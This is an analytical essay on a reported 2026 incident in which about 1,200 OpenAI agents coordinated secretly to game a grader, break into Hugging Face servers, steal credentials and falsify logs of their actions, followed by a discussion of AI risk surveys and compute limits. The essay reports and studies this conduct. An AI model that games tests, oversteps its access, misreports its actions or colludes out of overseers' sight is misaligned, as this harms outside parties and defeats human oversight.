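Two METR employees and Redwood Research's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents did. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to leave messages for one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and 13, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of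 an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, according to OpenAI. They downloaded four private collections of code and a limited amount of internal data, and stole credentials for several of the company's other systems. They went from access to one server to administrator access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models and datasets, and OpenAI says its own customers' data was not affected.

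### What the agents wanted

The agents were trying to pass ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which are probably impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing the task. They hesitated to rely on this method because they had read the research paper behind ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would also check how they had obtained the flag. Hundreds of them looked for ways to fool the grader. They attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of finding records that showed how the grader worked. But OpenAI's version of the grader checked only the flag, so the agents could already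 have earned full marks, and the attack did not raise their scores.

OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to training. It had trained the internal model to be persistent and to work with other agents when given a tool for it. In rare cases agents found other ways to communicate during training. Some also cheated successfully, and training rewarded them for it. The missing safeguards also contributed. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software its customers use, the models' tendency to attack outside systems fell by a factor of more than 100.

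### How they divided the work

One agent started the message board by asking for help with an impossible task. About ten hours later, a second agent with the same task and a much larger budget arrived, took over the first agent's notes and began handing out work. While the second agent was active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that could be traced to it. Other agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face and assigned parts of it to different agents.

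The group developed rules for pausing work and for objecting to a plan. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. The rules didn't always work. Agents ignored requests to pause and blocked one another's tasks. One announced a risky plan but allowed only about 40 seconds for objections.

Some agents gave up their own chances to help the group. An agent shuts down after it submits its answer, so it can't find out how the grader responded. "Recruiters" persuaded agents that were low on budget to run experiments that would probably ruin their own results but send useful information back to the others. One of these agents was reluctant at first, then reasoned that "fairness says go".

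In Anthropic's controlled experiment, copies of one model sabotaged each other because they had conflicting instructions. The agents at OpenAI had different tasks but no such conflict, since a general way to fool the grader would help them all. This is the best evidence so far that many AIs can side with each other against the wishes of the people running them, which Karnofsky's argument requires them to do. But their common interest was narrow and temporary, and nothing suggests they wanted power over people.

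Many of the agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was wrong or outside their task, but over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in. Pressure to conform within the group helped the misbehaving agents. One agent stopped to consider whether it should run unauthorised code, then went ahead when another posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

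### How people missed the signs

The agents acted openly. They first used OpenAI's systems as a message board on May 12, and a team at OpenAI noticed messages and forbidden internet access later that month. On June 27 a security alert led staff to another message board, but they decided they didn't need to stop the test. On July 4 the agents caused so much traffic that a server failed. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages. The company restarted its hacking tests on July 7, and the agents had a new message board the next day.

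The attack on Hugging Face lost most of its force by accident early on July 12, when a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended them unexpectedly. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

Agents inside OpenAI's network continued operating for another six days. By July 19 they had administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. That day, agents running a different model found material that earlier agents had left and used it to regain control of a system OpenAI thought it had secured. A group's knowledge can therefore outlast the agents that produced it. An alert the same day led OpenAI to stop the tests, and on July 25 it shut down the internal model completely.

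This evidence is mixed for Karnofsky's argument. More than a thousand agents were conspicuous, so a large conspiracy may be hard to hide. But the people who noticed did not understand how serious it was, or the information did not reach those who could act on it. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, though that estimate was made with hindsight.

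The records also have weaknesses. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI limited the independent investigation to July 7 to 13. The three investigators had far too many records to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them. Wijk and colleagues also found at least 96 records in which agents had falsified some of their own actions, mostly in small tests. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. These statements could both be true if they refer to different records, but investigators can't assume that an agent's account of its own actions is accurate. It is reassuring that the agents meant the falsifications to deceive the automatic grader, not people.

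### Whether one agent could have done it

Individual agents made the main discoveries in the attack on Hugging Face. One found working credentials that users had accidentally exposed on the internet, and later found the first way to extract private data from the company's servers. Another was the first to run commands on those servers. A persistent enough agent might have broken in alone, given enough time and luck.

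Having many agents made success depend less on luck. If each agent has a 0.1% chance of finding a way in and 1,200 agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1200, or about 70%. The message board added to this advantage because hundreds of agents could build on a discovery within hours.

The experiments on the grader show more clearly something that one agent could not do, because no agent, however long it ran, could see what happened after its own shutdown. Wijk and colleagues also concluded that the group reached other technical milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have. They based this judgement on the records, since nobody has run such an agent for comparison.

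### Speed or intelligence

Writers disagree about how capable such groups could become. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) argues that extra agents add much more speed than intelligence. They finish many jobs sooner, but their advantage on harder problems shrinks very quickly as the group grows and may disappear. Naam doubts that even billions of copies of today's models could make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems. He admits that there is little data and that better ways of dividing problems could change his conclusion.

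In the TIME essay *AI Colonies Are Coming*, Giansiracusa (2026) takes the opposite position. He argues that the frontier of AI is now what a colony of models can accomplish together, and that people miss this when they look at each model in isolation.

The Fermat project fits Naam's account well, because the agents took a known proof and finished it faster. The agents' mistake about the grader also fits, because over a thousand of them worked for days on a false belief that they had all drawn from the same paper. More copies would not have helped much if they had read the paper the same way.

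The grader experiments somewhat support Giansiracusa's view, as do the laboratory teams that solved games on which single agents always failed. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, may be an example on a much harder problem. According to the introduction to Naam's essay, many people credit the solution to a large swarm of agents, reportedly 10,000. That case also lacks a comparison group.

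None of these groups comes close to a million agents. The largest well-documented ones had about a thousand working together, so a forecast for a million extrapolates a thousandfold. These cases can't settle the question, but they fit Naam's claim about speed better than a claim that the group is far more intelligent than its members.

Speed alone can be dangerous. The attackers at Hugging Face needed less than 13 hours to spread from one server to several groups of servers, and OpenAI took more than a week to realise that its own agents were responsible. Naam's argument counts against a swarm of today's models turning into a superintelligence, but it is much weaker against Karnofsky's scenario, which doesn't require superintelligence. It also concerns copies of today's models, and models are still improving.

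### Chosen examples and checkable work

Cursor and Anthropic sell the kind of agents they wrote about, and they chose which projects to publish. Their successes are good evidence that such projects are possible, but don't show how often similar attempts fail. The few failures they mention, such as the 100-agent runs that kept crashing, suggest that the published successes followed a long period of trial and error.

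OpenAI had no wish to advertise the attack on Hugging Face, so its account is unlikely to exaggerate the agents' misbehaviour, though it could make them look more capable than they were. The public knows about the attack because Hugging Face noticed it. Any break-in by agents that the target company didn't notice would be missing from the evidence, and nobody knows how many of these there are.

The agents in the successful projects could check their progress, as could the laboratory teams that did best. Lean rejects an invalid proof immediately, so a thousand agents can make mistakes without spoiling one another's work. Agents writing software can similarly check whether it compiles. People had to step in where Cursor's agents had no such test, as with the overall design of the browser.

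The attack on Hugging Face shows the same contrast within a single group of agents. They were good at breaking into servers, where they could see at once whether an attempt had worked. But they misunderstood the grader, which gave them almost no feedback, and spent days solving a problem that did not exist.

Many goals that matter to people are more like the second kind. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026) describes the AI Village, where 27 agents spend eight hours a day on goals that last one to three weeks. One goal was to reduce global poverty. The agents can check whether they have sent an email or published a web page, but they can't learn within three weeks whether either made anyone less poor. In November, Anthropic could give its agents 59 intermediate steps toward Fermat's theorem that a computer could check, but nobody has a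 list like that for ending poverty or running a country.

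## How assumptions about size change risk estimates and compute limits

Nobody knows how large an AI system must be to be dangerous, so anyone who quantifies AI risk has to guess, usually without saying so. If the minimum size is small, more groups can build a dangerous system, satellites can't detect the work, and officials can't stop it by cutting the power to a few known sites.

### A worked estimate

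The numbers in this example are invented. Ana and Ben both think there is a 20% chance that powerful AI will have goals hostile to human control. They also agree on how likely people are to stop such an AI if it needs a small cluster of chips, a whole data center, or much of the world's compute. They disagree only about which of these is the minimum it needs.

| Minimum dangerous size | Chance that people fail to stop the AI | Ana's weight | Ben's weight |
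|---|---|---|---|
| A small cluster | 90% | 70% | 5% |
| A data center | 40% | 20% | 25% |
| Much of the world's compute | 10% | 10% | 70% |

Each of them multiplies the chance of failure at each size by the weight they give that size, adds up the results and multiplies the total by the chance of bad goals:

Ana: 0.2 × (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 14.4%

Ben: 0.2 × (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 4.3%

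Ana's estimate is more than three times Ben's, although they disagree only about size. With these inputs, someone certain that a small cluster is enough would get 18%, and someone certain that it takes much of the world's compute would get 2%. A disagreement about size alone therefore can't make one estimate more than nine times another.

Someone who has no idea which size is right might prefer not to weight the sizes at all. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues in *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance, not randomness, and that a single probability can hide this. Its example is a die that has a star on one side and may have one on three others, so the chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six. Similarly, someone ignorant about size could report a risk of between 2% and 18%. This range is more honest than a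 single figure of 10%, but it gives a government less help in deciding what to do.

### What the sum leaves out

The calculation uses the same 20% chance of bad goals for every size. But if a small cluster is enough, many groups will build dangerous systems, and only one of them has to have bad goals. Suppose ten groups build AI at the smallest size, three at the middle size and one at the largest, and each AI has an independent 20% chance of bad goals. The chance that at least one has them is then 89% at the smallest size, 49% at the middle size and 20% at the largest. With the failure rates unchanged, Ana's estimate rises to 60% and Ben's to 10%.

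But if every group used the same training method and made the same mistake, either all the AIs would have bad goals or none would, and the original estimates would stand. So assumptions about size change the risk estimates most for people who think developers will make different mistakes.

Bad goals and failed responses can also have a common cause. For example, the world might be equally likely to be careful or careless, and the dangerous size might be a data center. In the careful world, the chance of bad goals is 5% and the chance that people fail to stop the AI is 10%. In the careless world, the chances are 35% and 70%. The averages are 20% and 40%, as in the original example, and multiplying them gives 8%. But the true risk is 12.5%, because the two problems tend to occur together.

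The minimum size also shrinks as algorithms improve. If the compute needed fell by two-thirds each year, a system that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 15 in eight years. Even if Ben is right about the first dangerous AI, he could face Ana's problem within a decade.

The calculation also covers only an AI that people try to stop and can't. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that multiplying general factors such as capability and autonomy hides differences between routes to catastrophe. Gradual disempowerment, in which institutions stop needing people, requires neither hostile goals nor a failed defence. Cheap and widely used AI could produce this outcome whatever the minimum size for an attack. If Ana and Ben both gave it a 5% chance in the cases where no AI takes over by force, their totals would be 18.7% and 9.1%, so Ana's would be only about twice Ben's.

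### Surveys about speed and cause

Published surveys mostly cover how quickly AI will improve or what will cause a catastrophe. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023, covered both. For some questions, respondents were told to assume that AI could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up enormously within two years of that point, and an 80% chance within thirty. The median chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at every profession was 10% after two years and 60% after thirty. About 300 people answered each of these questions, and the medians had hardly changed since 2016. These researchers gave a sudden takeoff a real chance but thought a slower one more likely.

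The survey also shows how much the wording of a question can matter. Among 1,321 people asked for the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, the median answer was 5%. Among 661 others asked for the chance that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI, the median was 10%. Loss of control is only one way this could happen, so the second median should have been no higher than the first. Although the two groups were made up of different people, the gap is large enough that many respondents probably thought of loss of control only when prompted. Mentioning the size of the system might well have changed their answers too.

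Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to estimate the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe between late 2025 and late 2030. The experts gave one estimate assuming nobody made any new effort to prevent it, and another assuming governments and companies took practical, cost-effective measures. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers.

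| Risk | No new effort | Practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

These are averages, and they are high partly because the study used a low threshold for catastrophe. Any one of a million deaths, $100 billion in financial losses, or the collapse of democratic norms was enough. Saeri and colleagues note that earlier forecasting tournaments, which set the threshold at around 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

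The percentages can't be added up either, because one event could count under several headings. An AI that helped someone build a biological weapon, for example, would count as both a dangerous capability and a weapon. Eighteen of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more, but they overlap, and the study did not estimate the combined risk.

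MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* is useful for thinking about catastrophe without a sudden takeoff because it separates the causes. These include competition, concentrated power and a loss of human agency as people hand decisions to AI. None of them requires one machine to outgrow all the others. But five years is a short time for institutions to change, so the study offers little evidence about a decline that takes decades.

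### The 2026 forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, regularly surveys AI experts, the public and *superforecasters*, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. In May and June 2026 it asked for the chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios.

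| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The estimated risk over the century is five times as high under rapid progress. Forecasters on both sides attributed the increase to society having less time to adapt. But the scenarios also differ in what AI can do, so the increase isn't due to speed alone. The scenarios don't specify whether one machine or a million instances would do the work.

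An important disagreement was whether there would be enough warning. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws before an AI could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This did not count as restricting a first release, because the models were already out. It does show that a government can act quickly against a few identifiable developers, though tens of thousands of unknown groups would be much harder to stop.

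The Forecasting Research Institute survey *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines general AI as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on nearly all economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI exists before 2100 and, if so, expected it in 2050. The cost condition rules out AI that is too expensive to use widely, but it doesn't specify how much compute one system needs or how many systems could cause a catastrophe.

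Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the world's largest data centers to have a total capacity of 92 gigawatts by 2030, up from 36 in 2024. This is a forecast of the supply of compute and doesn't estimate how much a dangerous AI would need. The survey also shows the risk of relying on forecasts of AI ability. The median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 33% of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 did so shortly after the survey closed, though on a set of only 15 problems.

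### Why sceptics and worried experts disagree

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk, mainly superforecasters, and 11 experts in the field who were worried about it. Over eight weeks they read, argued and looked for events that would change their minds. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

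The groups understood each other's arguments, and both expected very capable AI this century. They disagreed about how long AI would take to get far beyond humans, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Size is relevant to the last two questions, but participants were not asked to estimate the risk for systems of different sizes.

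Size is unlikely to explain most of this gap. The worried group's final estimate was 167 times the sceptics', whereas size could account for a factor of nine at most in the invented example. That maximum would change with different failure rates, but size could produce a 167-fold difference only if people were almost certain to stop a large system.

The result also depends on the study's definition of existential catastrophe, which covered only extinction or a collapse that left the human population tiny or extremely poor for at least a million years. A rich world in which people had permanently lost their influence would not have counted. When the institute asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including very low human well-being, the median estimates were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group. The sceptics expected AI to replace humans as the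 main force shaping the future in 2450, while the worried group expected this in 2045. Many of the sceptics therefore thought a catastrophe this century was less likely than severe harm from AI eventually.

One of the short-term questions most likely to change minds was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But the institute calculated that answering one of its top questions would close only about 5% of the gap. Sceptics said real demonstrations would persuade them more than theory. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a partial demonstration, but it came after all the surveys described here.

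Track records don't yet show whether to trust superforecasters or experts more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers an earlier tournament with 169 participants. The two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, but their forecasts for the end of the century can't be checked yet.

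Background and workplace may influence opinions too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that the AI experts who know least about safety research are the least worried. Learning about the arguments may make people worried, or worried people may be more likely to read them. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and 20 of them named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies. The company researchers see more of the newest systems, but they also have more reason to believe in them.

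None of these surveys isolates the effect of size. A survey could do so by asking each respondent about the same AI, with the same abilities and goals, and changing only the number of chips it needs. The difference between a respondent's answers would show how much size affects their risk estimate. Without such a survey, we can't tell how much beliefs about size explain the actual differences in people's risk estimates.

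### Compute limits in treaties and laws

People who expect different sizes should also value different limits. Suppose governments could halve the chance of failing to stop an AI that needs a data center or more by watching only large sites. Suppose they could also search for small clusters and halve the chance of failing to stop an AI that needs only a small cluster. Ana's and Ben's estimates would change as follows.

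| Policy (invented effects) | Ana's estimate | Ben's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 14.4% | 4.3% |
| Watch large sites | 13.5% | 2.6% |
| Watch large sites and small clusters | 7.2% | 2.2% |

Watching large sites lowers Ben's risk estimate by two-fifths but Ana's by only a sixteenth. Searching for small clusters would lower Ana's estimate by another 6 percentage points and Ben's by less than half a point. Ben might reasonably decide that the search wasn't worth the harm to privacy and research, while Ana would think a law without it did very little.

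Real proposals differ in much the same way. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the strictest detailed one, a draft treaty by MIRI. The United States and China would lead it. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP would need approval and supervision, and runs above 10^24 would be illegal. The treaty would also ban using more than 10^23 FLOP to further train an existing model.

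The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 set much higher thresholds and don't ban models for exceeding them. The EU law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, so its developer must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The California law requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to report critical safety incidents, and the largest developers must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks.

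The table shows how many H100s would reach each threshold in 100 days, if each chip performs 10^15 FLOP per second.

| Threshold | FLOP | H100s needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI: approval and supervision | 10^22 | About 1 |
| MIRI: ban | 10^24 | 116 |
| EU AI Act: safety duties | 10^25 | 1,160 |
| SB 53: safety duties | 10^26 | 11,600 |
| GPT-6 Astra, for comparison | 9.4 × 10^26 | 109,000 |

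Jacob Cannell estimated that training a human-level AI would take 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. MIRI's ban begins at the bottom of that range and California's SB 53 at the top, so if he is right, a developer could train a human-level AI without coming under SB 53.

### MIRI's reasons for a low limit

A government would ideally limit an AI's abilities, but nobody knows what they are until after training, when it may be too late. Compute can be estimated in advance, and inspectors can check it by monitoring chips. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* describes compute as a rough measure of ability, which also depends on data, algorithms, later training and longer reasoning.

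MIRI set a low limit on training compute because nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take. It compares the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. It does not think the leading models of 2025 were dangerous in the relevant sense, although their training compute was far above its limit. MIRI set the limit low partly to leave a margin for error, but still calls it a gamble.

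The draft also allows for the delay before a treaty comes into force. MIRI expected this to take one to two years, with the compute needed for a given ability falling threefold each year. A run of 10^24 FLOP could then achieve what took 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP when the draft was written. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was close to the best of early 2025, took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is within that range.

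Low compute limits have major drawbacks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would give up useful AI and the American lead, could expose secrets to inspectors and could create openings for authoritarian control. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. Ana's estimate of 14.4% would justify a ban by that standard. Ben's 4.3% is below 10%, but still far higher than the risks that people accept from nuclear power.

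A treaty is also easier to enforce if dangerous AI needs a lot of hardware. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft explains that Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and TSMC relies on machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds. Inspectors could count new chips at a few factories. Finding chips already sold would be harder, and MIRI concedes that inspectors probably couldn't reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s.

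### Sixteen chips and two thousand years

One reader of the draft objected that 16 H100s are far too few to be a threat. He assumed that the largest training runs took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, that an H100 can perform 10^15 FLOP per second and that training would use half of that speed:

5 × 10^26 ÷ (16 × 10^15 × 0.5) = 6.25 × 10^10 seconds, or about 1,980 years

He thought the treaty could safely allow more because runs of that size had not caused a catastrophe. Even if algorithms became ten times more efficient, 64 H100s would need about 50 years to match the same run. Another reader added that 16 chips don't have enough memory for such a run.

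MIRI's team answered that an H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which cuts the time to about 990 years. More importantly, the treaty is meant to stop runs of 10^24 FLOP, not only the largest runs. Sixteen H100s could reach that limit in 730 days. MIRI thinks a run that long would be unprecedented and that somebody might notice it.

The reader's calculation is correct if algorithms barely improve. But after seven years of threefold annual improvement, the same 16 chips could match his frontier run in about 11 months. If algorithms improved 1.5-fold a year, shortening the run to one year would take almost 19 years of progress. The right limit on chips therefore depends on whether people can also stop the research that makes chips more productive.

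MIRI's draft would restrict research on methods that greatly reduce the compute needed for superintelligence, on more efficient AI chips, and on training one model across many scattered sites. It cites as a precedent the U.S. Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made some nuclear research secret as soon as anyone did it. Inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers as well as chip monitoring. Such rules could slow a large company whose staff know what it is working on, but they would be much harder to enforce against a few people with an idea and ordinary computers.

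Steven Byrnes expects the danger to come from such a group, and he thinks limits on large language models would miss it. He estimates that training a superintelligence would take about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. That is a fiftieth of the level at which MIRI would ban training and twice the level at which it would require approval, but the ten H100s he has in mind would not have to be in a monitored facility. The EU and California laws would not apply to the group.

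If Byrnes is right, only the limits on research have much chance of helping, and they would have to work before anyone recognised the decisive idea. If Ryan Greenblatt is right that a large cluster will reach dangerous ability first, limits on big training runs could delay dangerous AI by a year or more. The delay would be much longer only if governments used that time to prevent the smaller systems that would follow.

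The number of countries that have to agree to a pause also depends on how large a cluster dangerous AI requires. Scher and colleagues think a Chinese company would catch up after only about six months of an American pause, and that somebody else would catch up after perhaps a couple of years if both countries paused. If a small cluster were enough, many more countries could develop dangerous AI, and almost all of them would have to join the pause.

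### Many small systems under one limit

All three thresholds apply to the training of a single model. A hundred specialised models trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each would use almost as much compute in total as GPT-6 Astra, yet none would reach the EU's threshold. Even if the models together formed a patchwork AGI, each would still count in law as a separate, ordinary model.

A limit on training compute can increase the number of copies that the same chips can run. Under the scaling rule behind Tom Davidson's counts, a model trained with a hundredth of the compute takes a tenth as much compute to run. A model at MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP would use 1/940 of Astra's training compute, so the same chips could run about 31 times as many copies. Each copy would be less capable, and in the experiments on teams, one better model often did what several weaker ones could hardly do together. The limit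 would therefore still restrain a group of copies, but it would not cap the group's ability as it caps each copy's.

MIRI's treaty would also let people keep using models trained before it took effect, including the largest. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of existing models, so a ban on new training would not have stopped them from running. The treaty's limit on chips would restrict such agents more. By Epoch AI's estimate for very long tasks, 1,200 agents would need about 290 Blackwell chips, far more than the treaty would allow outside a monitored facility. Conspirators would have to spread the agents over many hidden sites or run them in monitored facilities.

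But inspectors might not recognise the danger. They would first check whether chips were training new models or running old ones, and running old ones would be legal. The treaty would also let them restrict how fast chips can exchange data, because large training runs need very fast connections. Agents that cooperate by sending each other text need very little bandwidth, so a limit that prevented secret training could still let a large group of agents work together.

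To catch such a group, inspectors would have to examine what running models are doing, or governments would have to limit the compute one owner can use to run agents. Either measure would affect ordinary business far more than a limit on training does. A company that serves millions of customers also runs a huge number of instances, and inspectors can't tell from its compute use whether those instances are answering questions or carrying out a plan of their own.

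Even a perfect ban on new training might come too late to prevent gradual disempowerment, because firms could keep replacing workers with existing models. MIRI notes that people worried about jobs might want a compute limit low enough that no new model is better than existing ones. MIRI itself aims to prevent superintelligence, and it accepts that the world may keep using existing AI.
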